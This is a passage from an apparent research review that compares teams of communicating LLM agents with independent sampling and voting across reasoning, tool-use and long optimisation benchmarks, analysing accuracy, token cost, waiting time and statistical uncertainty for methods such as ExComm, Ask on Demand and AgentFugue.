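Other researchers have warned about comparisons of this size. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found high variance between runs for all the models it tested and called accuracy comparisons on AIME 2025's 30 problems questionable. It recommended several runs, standard deviations and statistical tests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each combination of model and reasoning method 30 times on six benchmarks. The scores overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse the ranking. Costs also varied between runs, so cost comparisons need intervals too.

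The comparisons with equal numbers of agents are stronger. If the other tests have the same proportion of noise, the difference between two five-test averages has a standard error of about two points. The table gives the leads on that scale.

| Comparison with an independent vote | Lead over five tests | Approximate size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 communicating against 8 independent, Flash-Lite | 1.5 points | under 1 |
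| 4 against 4, Qwen3-235B | 3.9 points | 2 |
| 8 against 8, Flash-Lite | 5.8 points | 3 |

Communicating agents also scored higher on all ten individual tests in the two comparisons with equal numbers of agents. The ten results are not independent, since both models answered questions from the same five sets, but ten out of ten would still be unusual if the protocol had no effect. So there is fairly good evidence that these agents do better with the protocol than without it, but it is much less certain whether the protocol is a better use of the budget than more agents.

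### The missing controls

The most useful missing experiment would give independent agents different plans. Most of the gain on GAIA Level 3 came with the Diversification Module, and a cheaper method might have produced it. One model call could assign four approaches before the agents start, as the planners in an earlier section did for mathematics problems, and the agents could then work without waiting for one another. If they matched ExComm on Level 3, the checks of disputed facts would add cost and delay there for little benefit. If they did not, plans may need to change as the agents learn more, or the agents may need to share their findings.

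Another control would let the four agents finish independently and then spend the same checking budget on choosing among their answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rules for fair comparisons require both sides to have access to any outside verifier. In *ExComm*, both sides have tools, but only the communicating agents have a separate module that compares and tests their claims. The independent agents' answers are put to a vote without this check.

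Methods for making such a choice already exist. *TRACE* (2026) scores each finished search trajectory partly by the evidence that other trajectories found, then returns one of the existing answers. AggAgent, described earlier, beat a plain vote by a wide margin at little extra cost. Those results came from other tasks and stronger models, so the gains are not directly comparable, but they make it plausible that a good final check could recover much of the gain from agents correcting one another earlier.

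Final selection would fail on problems where no agent reaches the right answer, so correcting errors during the work has its clearest potential advantage there. The independent agents' pass@4 score would show how common such problems are. If at least one agent was nearly always right, the main difficulty would be choosing the right answer, but better selection could not close the gap if all four were often wrong.

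It is also unclear how much the agents benefit from their peers' claims rather than from an extra round of checking. A simple test would have the same module pick facts from one agent's beliefs and verify them with tools, without consulting the other agents. The self-revising baselines are similar, but in them each agent looks for its own mistakes. If a separate checker worked as well without comparing agents, disagreement would not be needed to find the errors, while a worse result would support the idea that conflicts between agents help the module locate them.

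Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes using a placebo to test claims about the content of messages, and his MMLU-Pro results show why this is useful. Agents that debated with real messages scored 56.7%, while agents that received messages from unrelated problems scored 55.0%. A placebo for the Consistency Module could send agents correct but irrelevant facts when the module would normally intervene, to test whether prompting them to reconsider has an effect by itself.

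The last gap is the size of the independent group. On AIME 2024, voting accuracy rose from 65.3% with four agents to 71.5% with eight, and it may have kept rising with more. Eight communicating agents cost more than eight independent ones because of the added modules. If the modules' cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, the fair comparison is a vote over between 9 and 16 independent samples, which the researchers did not run. An adaptive vote that stops once the answer is clear could leave budget for still more samples on the difficult problems.

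A majority vote that costs as much as four communicating agents would use between four and eight independent attempts. If it uses six, a straight line between the two measured scores predicts about 68.4% on AIME 2024. The communicating agents' 72.5% would then be a four-point lead at equal cost, which is encouraging but smaller than the standard error for a difference on 30 problems over three runs. The researchers could test votes of five, six and seven at little cost by drawing them from the eight attempts they already have.

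The researchers have released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Ask on Demand* (2026), which tests another form of targeted communication, describes ExComm as related work but does not use it as a baseline.

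## Sharing discoveries between agents on tool-use tasks

On tool-use tasks, agents soon see different pages, files and errors, so they can send each other evidence the others haven't seen. Independent attempts also repeat one another's tool calls, which makes sampling more expensive.

### The price of another attempt

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026), a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, measured this cost with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotPotQA, FEVER and GSM8K. HotPotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems and needs only a calculator. Simhadri compared a single agent with two ways of combining three separate runs, a majority vote and an extra model call that read all three runs and wrote an answer.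 The last column divides the extra tokens by the gain in accuracy.

| Test | Method | Gain over one agent | Tokens compared with one agent | Extra tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Vote | 6.1 points | 3.0 times | 306,000 |
| HotPotQA | Reading call | 4.4 points | 3.9 times | 596,000 |
| FEVER | Vote | 1.1 points | 3.1 times | 659,000 |
| FEVER | Reading call | 4.5 points | 4.3 times | 256,000 |
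| GSM8K | Vote | 3.5 points | 3.1 times | 220,000 |
| GSM8K | Reading call | 12.0 points | 3.7 times | 85,000 |

Simhadri concludes that sampling often uses three to five times as many tokens for small gains on tool-heavy tasks, and that it is more worthwhile in mathematics. The reading call fits this pattern, but the vote does not, since it gained more on HotPotQA than on GSM8K. The smallest gains are uncertain because the vote's accuracy on FEVER had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across three runs.

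In the logs, HotPotQA agents tended to repeat searches without finding the fact they needed, or to invent it, and a fresh run often failed the same way. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to fix without new evidence. One extra call to revise a single finished run added 10.2 points on GSM8K for 28% more tokens, but only 0.9 points on HotPotQA and 1.5 on FEVER. An agent that keeps repeating searches needs the missing fact, which another agent may already have found.

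### Asking a peer

In *Ask on Demand*, several agents attempt the same task, each in its own copy of the environment. Each agent has a tool for asking a peer for a fact when it needs one. A request has three fields: what the agent needs, what it already knows, and which decision depends on the answer.

Suppose the agents have to repay a roommate for groceries in AppWorld's simulated apps, and one of them can't find the amount. Its request could state that it needs the total, that it has already searched the text messages, and that it will send the payment if a peer has the figure or search the email if not. The system then handles the request in four steps:

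1. A small model, called the gate, reads the request and the asking agent's own context, then approves or denies the request. After a denial, the agent continues alone and can ask again later.
2. If the gate approves, a program searches the other agents' completed steps using BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by matching words. It chooses the one peer whose record contains the best match.
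3. A model call reads the relevant excerpts from that peer's record and writes a short reply, with citations and exact quotations.
4. The asking agent checks the reply against the quoted evidence and decides what to do.

The reply comes from the peer's records, so the peer keeps working. Those records leave out replies the peer received from other agents, so the system doesn't pass on second-hand answers. Unlike the Consistency Module in *ExComm*, the system doesn't run new tool calls to check a claim, but it can fill a gap in one agent's knowledge even when no two agents disagree.

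### Training the gate

An answer that looks useful may not change the result, so the researchers trained the gate on what happened after each request. They recorded complete team runs, restored the state just before a request, and continued from there twice, once with the request approved and once with it denied. In both continuations, the system approved each later request with probability one half.

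They repeated this for at least five pairs of continuations, and up to 20 if the results were unstable. With $n$ pairs, the estimated value of the request is

$$\widehat{\Delta R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(R_j^{\text{approve}} - R_j^{\text{deny}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the score of the result that the team finally submits. A positive value gives the request the label "approve", whatever it costs. If the value is zero, the label is "approve" only if approval reduced the remaining tokens. All other requests get "deny".

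For example, if the team succeeds in three of five approved continuations and two of five denied ones, the value is 0.2 and the label is "approve". One lucky run could produce that difference, so training gives unreliable labels less weight. The gate is a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers left the agents' models unchanged.

When the researchers trained a gate on the asking agent's own score instead of the whole team's, success on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 45.5% to 42.5%, the same as for agents that never communicate.

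Each label requires between 10 and 40 team continuations, which the reported running costs exclude. Three independent agents probably use about 420,000 tokens per WebShop task, judging by the figure for five agents, so ten continuations from a request halfway through a task would use about 2.1 million. The trained system saves roughly 33,000 tokens per task on WebShop, so it would have to run more than 60 tasks to save as many tokens as one label uses. The gate transfers to a smaller model and to larger teams without retraining, which spreads the cost of the labels, but the researchers trained a separate gate for each benchmark. Training also requires tasks that a program can score.

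### Results with three agents

The main experiment used three copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and submitted the result of whichever agent reported the most confidence. Agents using Ask on Demand completed 62.8% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 53.9% for independent agents, and used 9% more tokens. On WebShop, they completed 45.5% of tasks, compared with 42.5%, and used 8% fewer tokens.

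These leads amount to about 11 of 120 AppWorld tasks and 6 of 200 WebShop tasks. Each lead is about two and a half standard errors, based on the variation across three runs. The standard errors don't include the uncertainty from testing so few tasks. The AppWorld tasks also cover only 40 scenarios, so related tasks may succeed or fail together.

The researchers also changed one part of the system at a time:

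| Version | AppWorld | Tokens | WebShop | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 53.9% | 1.00 | 42.5% | 1.00 |
| Every request approved | 56.7% | 1.13 | 44.0% | 0.98 |
| Untrained gate | 57.5% | 1.11 | 45.0% | 1.00 |
| Trained gate, random peer | 58.3% | 1.13 | 40.5% | 0.97 |
| Trained gate, excerpts without a written reply | 60.0% | 1.15 | 41.5% | 0.98 |
| Full system | 62.8% | 1.09 | 45.5% | 0.92 |

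On AppWorld, approving every request produced less than a third of the gain. On WebShop, training the gate added only half a point, or one task, and its main benefit was saving tokens. Asking a random peer on WebShop did worse than not asking, so a poorly matched reply can hurt. On AppWorld, scores rose 4.4 points even when agents asked a random peer, perhaps because any agent that has used the same apps has useful information.

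### Five communicating agents against nine independent ones

With three agents on each side, the AppWorld comparison slightly favors the communicating agents, which used 9% more tokens. A second experiment with larger teams tests the budget better. The third column below is pass@k.

| Team on AppWorld | Submitted result | At least one success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 independent | 49.2% | 69.2% | 1.74 million |
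| 5 with Ask on Demand | 57.5% | 79.2% | 1.88 million |
| 7 independent | 52.5% | 80.8% | 2.45 million |
| 7 with Ask on Demand | 64.2% | 82.5% | 2.63 million |
| 9 independent | 55.8% | 88.3% | 3.09 million |
| 9 with Ask on Demand | 62.5% | 89.2% | 3.25 million |

Five communicating agents used 39% fewer tokens than nine independent ones and scored 1.7 points higher. That lead is only two tasks, so the token saving matters more. Seven communicating agents solved ten more tasks than the nine independent ones and used 15% fewer tokens.

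Every score is a whole number of tasks out of 120, which suggests a single run for each team. Teams of five scored lower than teams of three had averaged in the main experiment, both with and without communication. This could be chance, or picking the right result could be harder with more candidates.

Selecting the most confident agent's result discards many successful attempts. At least one of the nine independent agents succeeded on 88.3% of tasks, but the most confident agent succeeded on only 55.8%. With a selector that picked a successful attempt on 90% of the tasks where one existed, the nine independent agents would score 79.5% and the five communicating agents 71.3%. The larger group would then be more accurate, but it would still use 64% more tokens.

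At equal cost, communication would still help against independent agents with a perfect selector at the smaller budget, but not at the larger one. With 1.88 million tokens, linear interpolation between the scores for five and seven independent agents predicts about 72%, compared with 79.2% for five communicating agents. With 2.63 million, the same method predicts 83% for independent agents, level with seven communicating agents. A selector would also cost something to run, and on AppWorld it would have to judge changes to the apps' data rather than compare short answers.

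The WebShop results are less clear. Seven communicating agents succeeded on 48.0% of tasks using 0.75 million tokens, while nine independent agents succeeded on 46.0% using 1.08 million. But nine communicating agents succeeded on only 44.5%.

All these figures count input, cached and output tokens equally, so the dollar savings could be quite different. Each agent also needs its own copy of the environment, since nine agents with access to a real account could pay the same bill nine times.

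### Sharing before anyone asks

Other systems select what to share before any agent asks for it. In periodic sharing, agents exchange information at intervals, whether or not they need it. More selective systems store discoveries and let other agents look them up.

In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) gave parallel teams of agents a common memory. Each team has a lead agent that assigns steps to specialists, such as one that reads files. After every step, a model summarizes the result in 15 to 20 words, and a small trained controller decides whether to store it. Lead agents read the summaries and open the full entry when it looks useful. In one task, the controller stored the opening lines of a protein data file, which other teams also needed. In another, it rejected a Python run that ended in an error.

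Fioresi and colleagues trained the controller on 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. They rewarded it when the final answer was correct, with a bonus for entries that a team later used and a penalty for storing too much. They then used it on GAIA without retraining. The table compares three teams with and without the memory on GAIA's 165 validation questions.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory | Time without memory | Time with memory |
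|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.8% | 30.4% | 1,569 s | 892 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 49.1% | 1,005 s | 781 s |

With GPT-5.1, the accuracy gain is only two questions. The time saving is more substantial and occurs with both models, whereas *ExComm* adds delay.

Storing every step reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy to 44.2%, below that of teams with no memory. The trained controller still stored 85% of steps in a test on AssistantBench. An untrained model used as the filter stored only 44% in that test and scored 45.8% on GAIA, so which steps the system leaves out matters more than how many.

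Two Qwen teams with the memory scored 28.5% in 828 seconds, while five independent teams scored 25.4% in 2,034 seconds and ten scored 22.4% in 3,411 seconds. The two teams almost certainly used fewer tokens too, although Fioresi and colleagues report only time. They ran the experiments on one graphics processor, where parallel teams probably compete for computing power, so API users' waiting time might fall by less than these figures suggest.

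*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines shared notes with requests for more detail. When an agent's recent work fills a set amount of context, a separate model condenses it into a note of what the agent established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces the original text in the agent's context, while a shared hub keeps the full record. Another agent can specify which parts it wants to consult and what it wants to learn, and the hub writes an answer from the full text. The hub uses 9-billion-parameter models, trained first on examples from a stronger model and then on the results of complete team runs.

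Two DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with this hub correctly answered 71.2% of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 56.2% for one agent and 59.0% for a team in which a lead agent planned the searches and combined the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were 49.5%, 42.0% and 43.5%, respectively. The gains are large, but the main comparison doesn't include a pair of fully independent agents. Condensing the context could also help an agent that works alone, so some of the gain may not come from sharing.

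*Ask on Demand* compares all of these approaches with three agents per team:

| Method | AppWorld, 35B model | WebShop, 35B model | AppWorld, 4B model | WebShop, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 53.9% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| Periodic sharing | 54.7% | 42.7% | 24.7% | 29.7% |
| Learning to Share, adapted | 54.4% | 43.5% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| AgentFugue, adapted | 59.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% | 31.8% |
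| Ask on Demand | 62.8% | 45.5% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

Ask on Demand ranked first in three of the four columns and used fewer tokens than periodic sharing and Learning to Share in all four. AgentFugue used even fewer tokens in three columns, partly because it condenses the agents' contexts.

But only Ask on Demand had a component trained for these tasks. The researchers ran adapted versions of Learning to Share and AgentFugue, with a general-purpose model in place of the trained parts. Ask on Demand with an untrained gate scored 57.5% on AppWorld with the larger model, below AgentFugue's 59.7%, although it stayed ahead on WebShop. So we can't conclude from the table that waiting for a request is better than sharing notes in advance.

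### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a wider range of tasks. They compared a single agent with several kinds of team, including one whose agents debate as equals and a centralized one, in which a lead agent divides the work among three others and checks the results. The table gives average success rates.

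| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

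Financial research is easy to split among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news and a third studies a company's operations. PlanCraft is harder to split because each action depends on the one before. A single agent can make one item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Debate did somewhat better than the centralized team on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), but it also lost badly on PlanCraft.

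Kim and colleagues also ran agents that never communicated, and these did worse than a single agent on four of the six benchmarks. But the system joined their outputs without a vote, so this result is not evidence against majority voting.

The study describes its budgets as matched, with the same limit on total steps and the same number of reasoning tokens, but its other figures suggest that the teams used more. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could each take three steps per round for up to five rounds, or 45 steps in total. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralized team took 27.7. The teams' losses are convincing because they fell behind despite doing more work. Some of their gain in finance may come from that extra work.

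The best-known result of the study is that gains from coordination fade once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

where $z$ is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect reaches zero at $z = 0.17$, which corresponds to roughly 45%. However, the 95% interval for the first number runs from -0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie well to either side. The second number, which represents the fading itself, is no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues correct for testing many effects at once.

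Results for newer models on BrowseComp-Plus fit the general pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%. Other systems have gained from communication even when a single agent scored above the supposed 45% threshold. In *Ask on Demand*, a single agent completed 49.4% of AppWorld tasks, and three communicating agents still did 8.9 points better than three independent ones. Each communicating agent attempted the whole task and asked for help only occasionally, which increased token use by 9%, while the centralized teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The threshold may therefore apply better to teams that divide up a task than to parallel attempts that share a few findings.

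## Long tasks with an automatic score

Communication has produced its largest measured gains on tasks that take hours and return a score along the way. When one agent improves the score, it can post what it did, and the others can test the improvement before building on it.

### Five communicating agents against 33 independent ones

Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Each game has 6 to 10 levels and no instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying the controls. On each level, an agent could take up to five times as many actions as the human baseline. Single agents played each game 64 times, and teams of three and five played it 20 times each. A game counted as solved if any agent in the group cleared every level.

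Each agent on the team played its own copy of the game. An agent that cleared a level could post its moves in the shared log, but its teammates still had to make those moves themselves.

| Group | Average share of games solved |
|---|---|
| 3 independent agents | 1.4% |
| 3 communicating agents | 4.6% |
| 13 independent agents | 4.7% |
| 5 independent agents | 2.2% |
| 5 communicating agents | 8.0% |
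| 33 independent agents | 8.1% |

The five communicating agents did as well as 6.6 times as many independent ones. For teams of three, the ratio was 4.3.

The gain comes from a few games, because teams of five solved only four of the 25. The table shows those four, and its last column applies the pass@k formula to the 64 single attempts.

| Game | Successes in 64 single attempts | 5 independent | 5 communicating | 33 independent |
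|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 15% | 52% |
| A fourth game | 1 | 8% | 20% | 52% |

FT09 and LP85 account for 87% of the team's lead over five independent agents. LP85 is the best evidence that communicating agents can solve problems that independent agents can't, since no single agent finished it.

The figure of 33 agents is sensitive to chance because it depends on two games that single agents solved only once each in 64 attempts. If one of those two runs had failed, matching the team would have taken all 64 attempts, and if both had failed, even 64 would not have been enough. A little more luck on LP85 would have lowered the figure.

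The team of five wrote about 24 million output tokens per game, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. Park and colleagues calculate that matching its results with independent agents would take 4.9 times the team's tokens. The two figures are not quite consistent, because if five independent agents use a little over half of the team's tokens, 33 should use about 3.5 times as many as the team. Independent sampling costs more by either figure, but the comparison leaves out input tokens, and team members have to read the shared log as well as their own work.

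Giving the whole budget to one agent did not help. A single agent allowed five times the usual number of actions never finished SB26, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%.

### Why shared progress adds up

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs three improvements in a row, and a scorer confirms each one. Two agents would take these times to find them:

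| Agent | First improvement | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 5 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| B | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 9 hours |

If the agents work independently, the first result arrives after 8 hours. If they share every improvement at once, they need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours, because each stage takes only as long as the faster agent. With $X_{ij}$ as the time agent $i$ needs for stage $j$, the two completion times are

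$$T_{\text{independent}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}.$$

A team and the same number of independent agents do equally well on a task with one stage, but the team's advantage grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, each stage takes one agent an hour on average, and an agent is equally likely to succeed at any moment. A team of five then has a 99.5% chance of finishing within four hours, compared with a 4% chance that at least one of five independent agents does.

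The model assumes that agents keep searching in different directions after they share. If the five agents copy one another so closely that they search like two, their chance of finishing in four hours falls from 99.5% to 28%. The model also treats sharing as free and instant, so it overstates the advantage of a real team.

One of the team runs shows this kind of relay. The task was to write a program that packs shapes made of up to ten squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. Park and colleagues compared 60 single Sonnet agents with 20 teams of three, giving each run three hours. The best team scored 0.945, above the previous best published score of 0.894, and the best single agent scored 0.883.

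In the winning run, one agent suggested placing each shape where it touches the most filled squares, but its program was too slow for the idea to help much. A second agent read the suggestion in the log and wrote its own version, which was fast enough to try every orientation of every shape within the two-second limit. A third agent then changed the rule to also count contact with the walls of the rectangle.

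Another task was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced a 1,957-byte program in 96 hours. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461. Near the end, one of the communicating agents had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970. It combined its design with part of a teammate's and reached 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then saved two more.

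These results show what a team can achieve, but not what a buyer should expect from one run. For packing, Park and colleagues report only the best run of each kind, and for digit recognition they had only one team.

### The minimum budget per agent

Teams start more slowly than independent agents because they spend time reading, posting and choosing different approaches. Park and colleagues found that on each long task, independent agents did as well as teams or better up to a certain point.

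| Task | Team | When the team took a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 or 5 Sonnet 4.6 agents | After about 400,000 output tokens per agent |
| Packing, 3-hour limit | 3 Sonnet 4.6 agents | After about 1.6 hours |
| Packing, 72-hour limit | 4 Opus 4.6 agents | After about 2 hours |
| Packing, 72-hour limit | 4 Sonnet 4.6 agents | After about 4 hours |
| Digit recognition | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol agents | After about 1 hour and 100,000 output tokens in total |

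At the Fable 5.2 list price of $40 per million output tokens, 400,000 tokens cost $16, so output for five agents would cost $80 before the team moved ahead. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, it would cost $20. Input and tools would add to both figures. These amounts are only a rough guide because the threshold probably depends on the model and the task.

A single agent with the usual action budget did better on both LP85 and SB26 than a team of five agents that each received a fifth of that budget. None of the five got past level 1 on LP85 or level 3 on SB26.

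Communicating agents also did no better than independent ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the agents had plenty of budget but no reliable score. The official grader runs only after the agents finish, and the tests they can run earlier often cover just part of the task. One Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, two communicating agents solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%.

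That last figure is a pass@2 score. Without a grader, picking one of the two finished attempts at random will be right only 52.5% of the time. The communicating pair may therefore be the better choice when there is no grader, although the experiment included only two team runs per task.

### One hundred agents, ten teams or one

Wang and colleagues compared team sizes at a larger budget by running 100 agents as individuals, as ten separate teams of ten, or as one team. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on 12 tasks that included writing fast programs for graphics processors, locating a source of groundwater pollution, and proving theorems. Agents worked for 12 hours on every task except one, which lasted six. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes, but nobody assigned them roles or required them to use it.

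| Task | One agent, average | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention kernel | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Graph classification | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Pollution source | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Ad placement | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Language-model decoding | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

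The ten teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. Their largest gain was on the formal proofs, where agents had to fill gaps in a proof of Carleson's theorem written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The score is the percentage of gaps closed. The checker accepts or rejects each proof, so one agent can use another's result without trusting it.

On average, the teams scored 27% higher than the individuals, or 12% higher excluding the formal proofs. The winning scores are also uncertain because each task had only about ten team runs, so the best of ten teams is just the highest score among them. With 50 agents, where the researchers could average over many selections of five teams, the teams won on 11 of 12 tasks.

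The comparison gives teams and individuals the same number of agents and hours, but not the same number of tokens. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as individuals, depending on the task. Extra individuals would probably not have closed the larger gaps, since the first 50 agents produced 81% to 100% of the gain from 100. But on tasks such as ad placement, where the teams led by less than 1%, paying by the token could easily make individuals the better choice.

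One team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten, by 8% to 30%, on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. On two of those tasks, the large team also scored below the best of 100 individual agents. Agents tend to copy the leading solution, which spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a better one. In one nine-agent run on the pollution task, after one agent found a new best solution, six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. Separate teams can't copy one another, so they keep exploring different approaches.

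Each of these tasks had only one or two runs with 100 agents, and members of the largest teams saw only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts in the forum index. Ten agents is not always the best team size, since both teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100 on graph classification.

The teams' advantage shrank with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model. Teams still won clearly on the pollution source and the attention kernel, and narrowly on another processor task. Three tasks were ties. Individuals led at most budgets on the other two, including the formal proofs, where they were ahead by about a point at every budget. The result of 54.8 against 19.0 therefore shows how much a team can help with proofs that a single agent rarely manages, not with formal proofs in general.

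### How well the normal model predicts the gains

The normal model described earlier predicts the best score among many attempts from the average and standard deviation of their scores. Wang and colleagues used it to predict how much ten teams would gain over 100 individuals.

| Task | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | +222.7% | +187.7% |
| Browser exploit | +20.8% | +16.7% |
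| Graph classification | +12.7% | +17.0% |
| Language-model decoding | -7.2% | -7.9% |
| Pollution source | +10.5% | +22.1% |
| Attention kernel | +0.8% | +39.8% |
| Structural design | -17.5% | +1.7% |
| Ad placement | -28.0% | +0.7% |

The model correctly predicted whether the teams would win in 9 of 12 cases. This is a weak result, because always predicting a win would have been right in 10. The median error was 13 percentage points, about as large as the median gain.

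On the ad placement task, the model overestimates the best score because it assumes that a wider spread of scores makes very high scores more likely. A few failed runs raised the standard deviation of the individual scores to 17.9, but they added only low scores. The model predicts that the best of 100 agents will score about 107 on a scale that ends at 100. The actual best score was 77.3.

For the attention kernel, the scores of individual agents clustered just below 12, and only the teams got past that limit. The model could not account for the limit, so it predicted 15.5 for the best of 100 agents, nearly as high as its prediction for the teams.

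A buyer should therefore not choose between the two methods based on the model alone. The best few scores from a trial run would be a better guide, because the result depends on those and not on how badly the worst runs failed.

### Replacing the forum with a manager

Wang and colleagues also tried managed teams, in which one agent assigned work to the other nine and collected their reports. On all three tasks reported, these teams did worse than both forum teams and individuals at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5.

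Workers often had to wait for the manager and could not contact one another. The experiment therefore shows that a manager is a poor replacement for a forum, but not whether adding a manager to a team with a forum would hurt.

In forum teams, one agent sometimes took the lead without being told to. In one five-agent run, an agent spent five hours dividing up the search, settling disputes and giving teammates specific values to test. The others followed its plan, but one of them spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting, and the team finished fourth out of ten.

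### Teams of a cheap model against a frontier model

A buyer could spend the price of a large team on a stronger model instead. Wang and colleagues compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents with independent agents running GPT-5.6-sol. They priced GPT-5.6-sol by its tokens and each Qwen agent by its share of the GPUs. On most tasks, a Qwen agent cost $18.16 for 12 hours, so a team of ten cost about $182.

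On the same budget as five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. On the formal proofs, that budget covered eight teams, and the best scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best GPT-5.6-sol agent. On graph classification, three teams scored 86.9 and the five agents scored 84.6. GPT-5.6-sol scored higher on the pollution source, ad placement, the attention kernel and a task about balancing work across processors.

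The result depends on how the buyer pays. When Qwen was priced by tokens instead of processor time, its best set-up matched or beat GPT-5.6-sol on six of the eight tasks. However, the researchers used an upper estimate of GPT-5.6-sol's input costs, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token. They also did not test teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents, so the experiment cannot show whether the stronger model would also gain from a forum.

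### An organization trained to work together

The agents described so far used models without special training for teamwork. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 120 billion parameters to work in organizations. A chief executive agent reads the task and hires up to eight specialists, all running the same model. They share files and communicate through a message board and direct messages. During training, every agent received the same reward, based on the group's result.

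The researchers compared an organization with up to eight hires against two other uses of a similar amount of computation. In one, eight agents worked independently, and the same model was then called to read their work and pick an answer. In the other, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many output tokens as the organization. Accuracy in the table is an average over 14 benchmarks, and waiting time covers 12.

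| Method | Average accuracy | Waiting time compared with the organization |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | Usually shorter |
| One long-thinking agent | 55.9% | About 3 times as long |
| Eight independent agents and a selector | 55.5% | About 1.8 times as long |
| Organization with up to eight hires | 56.3% | |

The three larger set-ups were almost equally accurate on average, but they did well on different tasks. The organization scored 37.0% on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, and the independent agents scored 25.2%. The organization was also seven points better at writing research reports. The independent agents were nearly eight points better on command-line tasks and on hard web searches, where one of the eight agents often succeeded and the selector could recognize the right answer.

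The difference in waiting time was much clearer, with the organization finishing faster than the independent agents on all 12 benchmarks. On the command-line tasks, it took 32 minutes, compared with 106 for the independent agents. Independent sampling must wait for its slowest attempt and then for the selector to read all the attempts, whereas an organization can divide the task so that no agent does all of it. *ExComm* had the opposite result because its four agents each solved the whole problem and also had to wait for checks.

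Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the logs, assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens per second and reads 15,000. This leaves out delays caused by busy servers, so real waiting times could differ.

The results may not carry over to a model bought through an API. The trained model scored an average of 3.6 points higher as an organization than as a single agent, but two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, scored an average of 2.7 and 5.2 points lower across 16 benchmarks. Both did worse as organizations on 12 of the 16. They may have been unfamiliar with the message board and hiring tools, but most buyers' models would be too.

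Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. In the training runs, large teams did best when they spent 15% to 20% of their time on it. Training also made organizations more likely to hire a lead engineer. The lead did about twice as much production work as other specialists and used only 6.5% of its tool calls for coordination, while the others could read its work and message each other directly. The role was therefore quite different from that of the manager in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

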